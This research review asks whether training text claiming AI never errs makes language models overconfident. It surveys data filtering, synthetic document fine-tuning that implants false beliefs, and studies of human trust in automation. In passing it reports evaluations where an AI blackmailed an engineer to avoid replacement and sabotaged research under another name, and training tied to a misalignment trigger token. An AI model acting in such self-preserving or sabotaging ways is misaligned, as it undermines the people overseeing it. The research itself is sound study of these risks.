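A finding of no difference would be harder to interpret, because the blocklist was designed to catch text about hostile machines. An advertisement for "AI that never makes a mistake" could pass the filter if it contained none of the list's banned terms or negative words. The filter may therefore have removed more criticism of AI than praise.

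A developer worried about infallibility claims could remove, rewrite or label them, or add accurate accounts of AI error. The experiments on conduct and on harmful web text give some idea of how well each would work.

### Removing infallibility claims

Filtering out a kind of text doesn't always reduce the behaviour associated with it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that a program had scored for harmfulness. All the models then had safety training and a round of fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken such training. The researchers counted how often the models complied with harmful requests:

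| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The above, plus dialogues in which an assistant refuses | 25.1% |
| The above, plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst. According to the researchers, this was because it had never learned to recognise harmful material and so couldn't respond to it properly. Likewise, a model never trained on the claim that "AI is always objective" might be less equipped to disagree with a user who makes it.

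The more text about AI a developer removes, the more knowledge the model loses. Deleting nearly all of it would leave the model ignorant of a subject that many users ask about. In the discussion under their announcement, Tice and colleagues said they did not expect to recommend this, because models would understand AI much less well and give worse advice on its risks. Another participant warned that a model also needs such text to tell good AI conduct from bad. The same would apply to reliability, since a model could learn from articles about invented court cases that chatbots make them up.

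Removing only the sentences that assert infallibility would sacrifice much less knowledge, but it would also achieve less. A phrase list would miss most rewordings and would delete the claim from articles that quote it to refute it. A classifier that judged meaning could avoid some of these errors, but it would have to run over trillions of tokens. Either method would also leave the confident tone of human writing in place.

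### Adding accurate accounts of error

Adding text had the largest effect in the experiments on conduct, and it leaves the rest of the training data intact. Documents about AI error could follow the same pattern as the positive documents. One might describe an assistant that starts to cite a court case, notices that it can't confirm the case exists, considers citing it anyway because the user wants an answer, and decides to say it is unsure. Others could give measured error rates for particular kinds of task.

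General statements such as "AI often makes mistakes" would probably be a poor choice of text to add, because they give a model no reason to doubt one answer more than another. The model in the earlier example always states 80% confidence but gets 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 72.5%, so it is overconfident by 7.5 points. If the added text lowered its confidence by 15 points on every question, it would be underconfident by 7.5 points. Its calibration error would still be 0.075, its confidence would still not distinguish easy questions from hard ones, and users would see more doubt about its answers to easy questions, which are nearly always right.

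Such text would also become outdated, like old news reports about AI. Documents that describe when errors happen, such as when a source is missing or a long calculation goes unchecked, would stay accurate longer than lists of what AI can't do.

Accounts of AI error, unlike claims of infallibility, could also conceivably make themselves true. *Alignment midtraining for animals* points out that expert writing about chatbots dwells on their vulnerability to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safety training, and suggests that this may be a key reason the weakness has been so hard to remove. By the same logic, a model that read a great deal about AI systems making careless mistakes might make more of them. Documents in which the AI catches its mistake should carry less of this risk than those that end with the mistake.

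Developers would need to check accuracy as well as confidence afterwards. The positive documents about conduct lowered average test scores by up to four points, and a model that became less accurate while its stated confidence stayed the same would be more overconfident.

### Rewriting and labelling claims

Rewriting changes how a document presents a claim but keeps its information. Maini and colleagues had a language model turn harmful web pages into lessons, conversations and other formats that explained what was wrong with them. For example, it turned a page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Adding the rewritten text to the training data produced a safer model than training on ordinary web text, whereas filtering alone produced a less safe one (see the table above).

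A language model could rewrite an advertisement that says "our AI never misreads an invoice" as a report that the company makes this claim but gives no test results. A model trained on the rewritten text would still learn that the product exists and what it does. It would also learn that companies make such claims, which is useful when a user repeats one. But the rewriting model might invent test results, soften true statements or add the same disclaimer to millions of pages.

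Labeling adds a marker to a text and leaves the original words in place. Maini's team inserted a special token at 5% of positions in harmful passages, so that the model learned to predict it near such content. When the finished model wrote an answer, a search procedure kept several possible continuations and discarded those most likely to lead to the token. Together with the rewritten text, refusals and lessons, this reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded to 8.4%. When the labels appeared only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

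Young, in work connected with Geodesic, describes a newer experiment that midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that are misaligned in a special mode, indicated by a new token, and well-behaved otherwise. The model could then learn misaligned behaviour for that mode without it spreading everywhere. A developer might similarly mark promotional text about AI, so that the model could write advertisements on request without adopting their claims as facts about itself.

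The timing of these changes may matter too. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started adding rewritten text, refusals and labels at different points in a 600-billion-token run. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models had trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the run. With the search procedure that uses the labels, adding the changes from the start worked best. Models trained on only safe text throughout were again the least safe with ordinary generation. They also answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for models trained on the changed text from the start, although general scores differed little.

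Labels can also make a model too cautious. With the search procedure, models that received labels early refused slightly more harmless requests. Labeling claims of AI infallibility could similarly lead a model to avoid all confident statements because they resemble the labeled text.

The labels would have to be accurate to prevent this, and some claims are hard to label. "This program never makes an arithmetic error" may be true of a calculator. "AI never gets tired" is true in that software needs no sleep, but misleading if it implies that an agent works as well in its tenth hour as in its first. A classifier that marked all such sentences as false would train the model to treat reliable software as unreliable, possibly including itself.

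## Experiments that fine-tune models on documents asserting a claim

Fine-tuning an existing model on a few thousand documents costs far less than training a new model for every version of the text, so researchers can isolate a single claim and see how widely it affects the model's answers. These experiments test the second and third steps of the hypothesis, in which a model learns a claim about AI from text and then applies it to itself.

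### From reading to acting

*Taken out of context* found that GPT-3 acted on descriptions of chatbots, such as the German-speaking Pangolin, much more often when the training text paraphrased the descriptions than when it repeated them word for word. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model performed the right task in at most 6% of tests, which the researchers did not consider a real improvement on the 2% it managed without training. After training on 300 paraphrases instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", it performed the right task in 17% of tests.

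Even the smallest models learned to recall what each chatbot did, but they were much worse at doing it themselves. In the harder variant, where the prompt didn't name the chatbot, the best model succeeded in 9% of tests. A model trained on a slogan copied across thousands of web pages may therefore learn little more than to repeat it. Many differently worded claims of infallibility would be more likely to change its behaviour, and they also remain when a developer removes duplicates.

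A model must also recognise that a fact is about itself. The researchers compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He now knows the fact, but he won't take the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model could make this connection from its own behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, gave it a conversation in which it appeared to have replied in the style of one of them, and asked for its name. After German replies, it could identify itself as Pangolin. It mostly failed to recognise itself as Axolotl, which favours words that begin with a vowel, or as Albatross, which answers every yes-or-no question incorrectly. Noticing that a reply is wrong is harder than noticing that it is in German, because it requires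 knowing the right answer. A model that has learned that "AI never errs" may have similar trouble noticing that its own answers don't fit the description.

### Descriptions and rewards

Descriptions can also affect what a model learns later from rewards. In another experiment in *Taken out of context*, a small model wrote film reviews and received up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for writing in German. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. A model trained on the descriptions of Pangolin soon learned to write in German, and after 500 training steps 88% of its reviews were in German. A model trained on the same text without those descriptions never learned to do so.

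Infallibility claims could interact with a reward in the same way. Leng and colleagues found that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and a model trained on infallibility claims might produce such answers earlier in training. But models often sound confident already, while they hardly ever answer an English prompt in German by chance. Training would therefore eventually reward confidence in any model, so the claims might speed up the change without being necessary for it.

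### A possible mechanism

Models can sometimes describe a tendency they learned through training in how to act, even if no text attributed it to them. In a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, models learned from examples to choose the riskier of two options, although the examples didn't label either option as risky. When asked, the models could report that they were risk-takers. A developer that rewards confident answers might therefore end up with a model that calls itself confident, regardless of the claims about AI in its training text.

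Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the mechanism behind this and similar results. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B by adding a small set of weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. They then measured what the adapter added to the model's *activations* (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. At nearly all of these positions, the additions lay along the same line.

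The researchers could often reproduce the effect of fine-tuning by adding one fixed set of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the model's activations. For a model trained to make safe choices, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious", "lowering" and "clarinet". Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represented caution internally, and that fine-tuning pushed its processing in that direction.

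Their training data consisted of examples rather than documents that assert a claim, so the mechanism may not apply to such documents. If it does, documents about infallible AI might make a model more certain in general without teaching it anything about AI, and documents about surgeons who never make mistakes could have the same effect.

### How firmly models hold an implanted claim

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of about $80. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages to keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated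 conversations.

They then tested whether the model behaved as if it believed the claim. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Fine-tuning on the documents influenced even these indirect answers. Putting the false claim in a system prompt often influenced them too, but a model prompted this way tended to abandon the claim when challenged.

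Claims learned from documents were harder to correct. Most persisted after the model was warned that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, and after four rounds of argument with another model. In a separate test on the reasoning model Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. One model was trained on documents saying that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. It used the false law in physics problems, but it could identify the error when the researchers showed it a text stating that law and asked what was wrong. Similarly, a model could act as if AI were infallible but deny this when asked.

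Slocum and colleagues also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. A standard probe classified most implanted claims as true. A stricter probe distinguished most of them from genuine knowledge, but not the most plausible ones. The probability the original model gave to a false claim was also a good predictor of how successfully fine-tuning would implant it.

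The claim "AI never makes mistakes" contradicts much of what a model learns in pretraining, including many examples of software bugs and invented court cases, whereas a modest exaggeration such as "AI reads scans more accurately than most doctors" does not. If Slocum and colleagues' results apply here, fine-tuning should instill modest exaggerations more firmly than literal claims of infallibility, and a study that tested only the literal claims could miss most of the effect.

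### Consistency, repetition and credibility

To find out why some documents work better than others, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones that were vague, contradicted the intended story in places and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had a language model revise the documents to improve one quality at a time. Making the documents more consistent or more direct in stating the claim substantially strengthened the implanted belief. Making them more realistic had a much smaller effect.

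The credibility of the source had no clear effect. The model adopted the documents' claims equally well whether the researchers attributed them to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the model's belief on some tests, but the change also made the documents more generic.

When the researchers used fewer kinds of document but kept the total at 40,000, the model answered direct questions about the claim in much the same way. However, it applied the claim less to related tasks. The model typically began to adopt the claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens.

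*Taken out of context* seems at first to contradict the result on credibility. The paper trained GPT-3 on two fictitious outlets' descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. The outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, disagreed about every chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained unsourced descriptions, each agreeing with one outlet. When these agreed with TechNews 75% of the time, the model gave TechNews's version for 92% of the remaining chatbots. When they agreed with each outlet equally often, it gave TechNews's version for 60%.

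The two results are compatible. GPT-3 had evidence of which outlet was usually right, evidence that a famous name alone doesn't provide. Slocum and colleagues' documents also all supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between conflicting sources. The results suggest that a respected newspaper's name would add little credibility to a vendor's claim of infallibility, but that a model might learn to discount vendors' claims if other text regularly contradicted them.

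Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that web text about AI should implant a belief in AI infallibility only weakly, because that text is inconsistent. This is an inference, since they varied consistency within a set of added documents rather than across a whole training collection. Many of the false claims they implanted took hold even though they contradicted what the model had learned earlier, so a one-sided collection added late in training could override the mixed claims the model learned from the web.

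Contradicting a claim in the training data may also offer less protection than expected. *Negation Neglect* (Harry Mayne and colleagues, 2026) found that models can adopt claims that the training documents explicitly mark as false. A model trained on a report that a company falsely advertised 98% accuracy might learn the figure but not that it was false. If this happens often, some online criticism of infallibility claims would reinforce those claims.

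### A claim in the prompt

A model can also encounter an infallibility claim during use, for example when its search tool returns a vendor's page. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that a false statement in the prompt usually has a shallow effect. They placed false facts in a marked part of the system prompt and asked Qwen3 8B simple questions about them. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. The original model's belief rate was 9%. When it relied on a false fact, it almost always cited the prompt.

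The researchers then trained the model on documents about many false facts, each preceded by the relevant fact in the marked section. They tested it on facts that had not appeared in training:

| Number of facts in training | Belief rate on new facts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

The resulting beliefs were weaker than those of models trained on documents about one specific fact, especially when a user pushed back. Further training with a penalty for citing the prompt raised the belief rate on some tests. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training targeted nearly the same measure they used for testing, so the belief may be shallower than the higher scores suggest.

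A model that has not been fine-tuned will therefore probably treat "our AI never makes mistakes" in a search result as the vendor's claim, while the same sentence in its training data is not marked that way. The study used small models, though, and none of its main results concerned claims about AI.

The study also found that models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real entities from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral called orrenite. A model with this problem might answer confidently about things that don't exist, whatever its documents said about AI. This is another reason for tests of confidence to compare models trained on equal amounts of generated text.

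### Beliefs about users

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used comparisons of this kind to study beliefs about the people who use AI. Their design could be adapted to study beliefs about AI itself. The researchers collected 1,625 scenarios, such as a researcher surveying the literature in a field, from public reports on how people use chatbots. They used these to generate four sets of 12,358 training documents, which differed only in the motive they attributed to most users: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate goals, or simply completing the task. They then trained three copies of Qwen3 32B on each set.

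The models adopted the view of users that their documents presented, and kept it after a warning that their training had included false information. To see whether this affected decisions, Kumar and colleagues had the models play a trust game. The model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. The table shows the average amount sent after the model saw a record of ten earlier exchanges.

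| Other player and record | Model trained on helpful users | Model trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| User of an AI assistant, generous | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device, generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person, exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The model trained on exploitative users distrusted people, especially users of AI assistants, but not machines with the same record. It also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. Most of the main results also appeared in an OLMo model. One exception was the finding that the distrustful model sent more to an exploitative device.

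Small amounts of text were enough to change the models' stated beliefs. When documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training tokens and web text the rest, the model endorsed the claims about users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. But this was a short fine-tuning run, and all the added documents agreed with one another. A similar share of infallibility claims on the web might have much less effect, because they are scattered among criticism and years of other text.

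The models' decisions didn't always follow their stated beliefs. The model trained on exploitative users scored lowest on a questionnaire about trust, yet when it had no record to go on, it sent strangers more money than the original model did. Similarly, a model trained on infallibility claims could rate AI as nearly perfect without becoming more confident in its own answers.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the documents' tone or general subject could explain the results. A model trained on Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AI endorsed the claims about exploitative users only 7.8% of the time. Documents about misfortunes that were nobody's fault didn't produce the same beliefs either. The specific claim about users therefore seems to have mattered more than a gloomy tone or the subject of AI.

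### How developers teach a model about itself

Developers already use documents to shape how their models describe themselves. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a 20,000-word description of the model's values and character. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how the company uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*.

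In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe experiments at Anthropic with generated documents about the constitution. They trained base models on these documents, then on ordinary conversations. They also converted the documents into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant gives the same information. Models learned the content better from the documents than from these conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the conversations may teach a model that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about itself.

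The documents also changed behaviour that they didn't describe. In a staged test where an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. OpenAI ran a larger trial of documents about AI and found much smaller effects.

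After training on the documents, models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", which is the most relevant result for the infallibility hypothesis. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished model. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. If a model trained to be Claude doesn't fully apply a description of Claude to itself, it may apply a general claim about AI even less.

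Another set of experiments suggests that training on explanations generalises better than training on examples alone. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios like the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked at least as well with far less text, and improved behaviour more on a broader set of tests. These results favour training on documents that explain when AI errs over training on many examples of an assistant saying "I could be wrong".

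Lindsey (2026) nevertheless writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This limits what a developer can achieve by training on documents, but it should also limit unintended influences, including those of infallibility claims.

### A direct test

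No known study has used these methods on claims about AI's reliability. Kumar and colleagues sort the beliefs implanted in earlier work into beliefs about the world, about the model's own training and situation, and about how AI systems behave. None of their examples is about how often AI makes mistakes.

A direct test could adapt their design. Researchers would write a large set of scenarios in which someone relies on an AI system or a human expert, and generate four versions of each document. For a company that processes invoices, the versions might assert the following:

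| Set of documents | Claim about invoices |
|---|---|
| AI rarely errs | AI systems read invoices almost without error |
| AI errs at stated rates | AI systems misread one in 20 printed invoices and four in ten handwritten ones |
| Human experts rarely err | Experienced accountants read invoices almost without error |
| Neutral | Companies use AI systems to read invoices |

All four versions would have the same length, format and level of detail. None should include speech by an AI, because a model could learn a confident tone by imitating it. The researchers should phrase each claim in many ways and include modest exaggerations as well as literal claims of infallibility.

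The documents should come before post-training, as web text does. The researchers would start with copies of one base model, train each copy on one set of documents mixed with ordinary web text, and then give all the copies the same post-training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this order when they taught two models different explanations for the same taste in cheese.

After post-training, the researchers would ask each model how accurate AI systems are in general and how accurate it is. They would then give it questions unrelated to the documents, record its stated confidence in each answer and mark the answers. Unrelated questions matter because added documents tend to have the strongest effects on tests that resemble them.

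### What different results would mean

Suppose all the models answer 60% of the questions correctly. The model trained on neutral documents estimates that AI in general gets 70% right and that it does too, and its average confidence in its answers is 75%. The table shows five possible results, again with invented numbers. The first three columns of percentages are for the model trained on "AI rarely errs", and the last is for the model trained on "human experts rarely err".

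| Result | Estimate for AI in general | Estimate for itself | Confidence in answers | Confidence after documents about human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 70% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Learns the claim about AI | 95% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Also applies it to itself | 95% | 92% | 75% | 75% |
| Also becomes more confident | 95% | 92% | 88% | 75% |
| Becomes more confident for another reason | 95% | 92% | 88% | 88% |

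The second, third and fourth rows correspond to the steps of the hypothesis that concern the model. In the fourth row, overconfidence rises from 75 − 60 = 15 points to 88 − 60 = 28, so the claims about AI account for the 13-point increase. In the fifth row, the first three figures are the same, but documents about human experts raise confidence just as much. In that case, the model has probably learned to sound certain from text about certainty, as the steering-vector explanation predicts. Results could also fall between these two rows; if the documents about human experts raised confidence to 84%, only 4 of the 13 points would be specific to AI.

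If confidence rose to 88% but the model's estimate for itself stayed at 70%, the model would have become more confident without applying the claim to itself, so the hypothesis would be wrong about the mechanism.

Training on the documents with stated error rates would show whether their claims affect the model's confidence or whether the subject alone does. If confidence fell to around 60%, the model would have learned from the claims. If it rose to 88%, reading about AI and accuracy would be enough to raise confidence. The researchers should also check whether these documents improve discrimination, since they state that error rates are higher for some kinds of task than for others.

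These comparisons hold only if every model still answers about 60% of the questions correctly, because a drop in accuracy would raise overconfidence by itself.

If added documents making up 10% of the training data raised a model's confidence, that would show that infallibility claims can have this effect, but not that the web contains enough of them to produce it. Researchers would need to find the smallest share that still has an effect and compare it with how common such claims are in a real training set. If even a 10% share of consistent documents had no effect, the much rarer and more contradictory claims on the web probably wouldn't either.

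The experiment would also need enough training runs, because two models trained on the same documents can differ by chance. Suppose the average confidence of such models varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. With n runs for each set of documents, the standard error of the difference between two sets is:

4 × √(2/n)

With three runs, as in Kumar and colleagues' study, the standard error is 3.3 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 9 points either way. Three runs are therefore enough to detect the 13-point rise, but not the 4-point difference between documents about AI and documents about human experts. With ten runs, the margin falls to just under 4 points.

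## Experiments on people who use automated advice

Claims that AI is infallible could make people trust a chatbot too much without affecting the chatbot itself. Someone who has often read that computers don't make mistakes may bring that belief to their first conversation with one. Experiments on users therefore have to separate what people already believe from what the model's answers lead them to believe.

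These experiments also have to separate what people believe about a system from how they use it. *Overtrust* is believing that a system is more reliable than it is. *Overreliance* is following a system's advice when the advice is wrong. A person in a hurry might copy a chatbot's answer without thinking it especially reliable. Someone who thinks the chatbot is nearly perfect might still check its answers because the stakes are high.

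Regular users of chatbots don't seem to expect perfection. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the answers they had seen at 3.39 for accuracy and 3.14 for trustworthiness. About four in five had received at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous month. Respondents averaged 3.10, close to the neutral midpoint, on whether they assumed that AI answers were accurate unless proven otherwise. But the survey left out people who rarely use chatbots, whose expectations probably depend more on what they have heard.

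### Following an aid that is known to be imperfect

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a classic experiment on automation bias. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the monitor sometimes made mistakes but the other instruments never did.

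The flights included 100 events. The monitor failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six. Students with the monitor followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

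Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a reason for alarm about cockpit design, but students who had the monitor did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it, though they made mistakes that the other group didn't.

The students' estimates of the monitor's reliability matter most for the infallibility hypothesis. The monitor announced 94% of events, but the students estimated 81%. They also underestimated how often its instructions were right. They therefore relied too much on the monitor even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. They may have stopped looking at the gauges, or they may have looked but given more weight to the monitor. Neither explanation requires a belief that machines don't err, so overreliance among chatbot users isn't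 evidence of that belief.

### The perfect automation schema

The *perfect automation schema* is a set of expectations about how machines perform. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues describe two parts. The first is the expectation that an automated system will work almost without error. The second is a lack of forgiveness once it fails, also called all-or-nothing thinking. A driver with both might follow a navigation system without question for months, then switch it off for good after one wrong turn.

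Researchers used the schema to explain a puzzling result from experiments in which nearly 275 students searched images for a target with help from a machine or another person. The students rated the automated aids more favourably than the human ones but were more likely to ignore the automated aids. Someone who expects a machine to be perfect might well prefer it in principle and then stop using it after a mistake.

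The first part of the schema is close to the belief that a claim of infallibility would produce. The second part would turn that belief into distrust as soon as the user noticed an error. So it matters whether the two parts occur together.

In three studies published in 2019, people with higher expectations of machines trusted an automated system more, but all-or-nothing thinking had no such relationship with trust. Two of the studies used a simulated interaction with a robot, and the third asked F-16 pilots about a system that automatically acts to stop the aircraft from hitting the ground. The findings are correlations, so they don't show that the expectations caused the trust. A pilot who had good reason to trust the safety system might come to expect more of machines in general.

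In an earlier questionnaire, people's answers to questions about the same part of the schema were too inconsistent with one another. Gibson and colleagues wrote a more consistent version, but it predicted about as well as the old one whether people found a system trustworthy, intended to rely on it or would endorse its use. The old questionnaire's inconsistency is therefore unlikely to explain the results for trust.

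### AI and human advisers before and after an error

If the schema is right, people should trust a machine more than a human adviser at first, and lose more trust in it after a mistake. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tested this in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* with a simulated medical X-ray task. They told participants that the advice came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then contained errors, and then became perfect again.

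Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Trust fell after errors, then recovered, and participants forgave the AI about as readily as they forgave the humans.

Three earlier experiments, with about 820 people, had already contradicted the schema. Participants assessed loan applications, examined simulated X-rays or judged containers at a chemical plant. They received recommendations from an AI, a conventional decision-support program or a human expert, and half of them saw one obviously wrong recommendation. They trusted the human most in every setting. In the X-ray task, average trust was 82.6 for the human and 65.7 for the AI. Participants were no more forgiving of the human's error than of the machines'. They also underestimated how reliable the advice was, putting it at 77% in the X-ray task when the advice was right at least 90% of the time.

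These results are evidence against both parts of the schema, at least when the alternative is an expert. The first part may still hold when the alternative is a less qualified person, since Rieger and colleagues' participants trusted the AI more than the novice, and older studies did not describe their human advisers as experts. Like people, the language models that Bo and colleagues tested in 2024 gave answers that expressed more trust in human experts than in algorithms.

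Participants' preferences changed when they imagined being judged themselves. They were more willing to let a machine alone decide on their loan than a human alone. In the X-ray task, this held for the conventional program but not for the AI. The researchers suggest that people expect machines to be fairer and more consistent. If so, people can believe a machine is objective while doubting its accuracy, and they may accept "AI has no bias" more readily than "AI makes no mistakes".

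### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, typically after seeing it make a mistake. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), reports that people quickly lose trust in algorithms that get things wrong, especially on tasks they consider easy.

Aversion to automated advice can coexist with automation bias, although the two seem to be opposites. Everett and colleagues distinguish between judging a system trustworthy, being willing to depend on it and actually depending on it. They cite a study in which people said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions, but changed their judgements about as much after hearing from either. Skitka's students showed a similar mismatch. People can therefore report aversion on a questionnaire without showing it in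 their behaviour.

The two effects may also involve different errors. Automation bias concerns errors that people fail to notice or act on, while aversion follows errors they notice. A belief that AI is infallible could contribute to both by discouraging users from checking, so that most errors pass unnoticed, and by making the first obvious error more of a shock. If researchers measured trust only once, they could then find that infallibility claims raise or lower it, depending on whether they measured it before or after that error.

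### What users can tell from a model's answer

Chatbots normally answer without giving a probability, so users have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well users do this. It used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o for trivia.

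The researchers first recorded each model's internal confidence, which was the probability it gave to the letter it chose for exam questions and P(True) for trivia. They then had each model explain its answers. The 122 participants in this first experiment each read 40 questions and the accompanying explanations, without seeing the model's internal confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

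The model's internal confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones:

| | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities. Users were also less well calibrated than the models. On the exam questions, this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. Their calibration error for GPT-3.5 was about 0.29, and it was almost the same whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject.

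The amount of overtrust depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included more doubtful answers than a user would normally encounter. The models got only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions right. A user who expected the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident without having an inflated view of AI. The low AUROC is harder to explain this way, because a general expectation about AI raises or lowers confidence in all answers alike.

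#### The effect of wording and length

In a second experiment, 179 other participants read explanations in nine versions, which combined three degrees of certainty with three lengths. Each explanation began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The long versions typically had between 64 and 115 words and the short ones between 24 and 34. The shortest contained only the answer and the statement of certainty.

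Users trusted an answer more when the model sounded more certain. They also trusted longer explanations more, although these didn't help them recognise errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of certainty. A model can therefore gain trust by writing at length, without claiming to be reliable or sounding especially sure.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They selected the ratings from the second experiment in which wording and confidence already matched, rather than testing a chatbot that worked this way. If the model's internal confidence in an answer was low, for instance, they kept only the ratings from people who had read the "not sure" version. In this selection, users were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment.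 Their calibration was still generally worse than the models'.

But the matched wording didn't help people answer the exam questions themselves. Across all the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants didn't know the subjects well, and knowing that an answer is doubtful isn't enough to identify the correct one. Honest wording can therefore reduce overtrust without improving decisions when users have no way to check the answer.

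### Showing which parts of an answer are uncertain

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people received eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants could check the answers by following the links in them or using a Google search panel. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw individual words shaded according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

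| | No uncertainty shown | One score | Score for each step | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, including when it was wrong, and didn't improve their accuracy. One possible reason is that the unshaded words looked verified. A token can also have a low probability just because the model had several good synonyms to choose from, so a shaded word may not mark a doubtful fact. Some participants found that the shading guided their attention, but opinions were divided.

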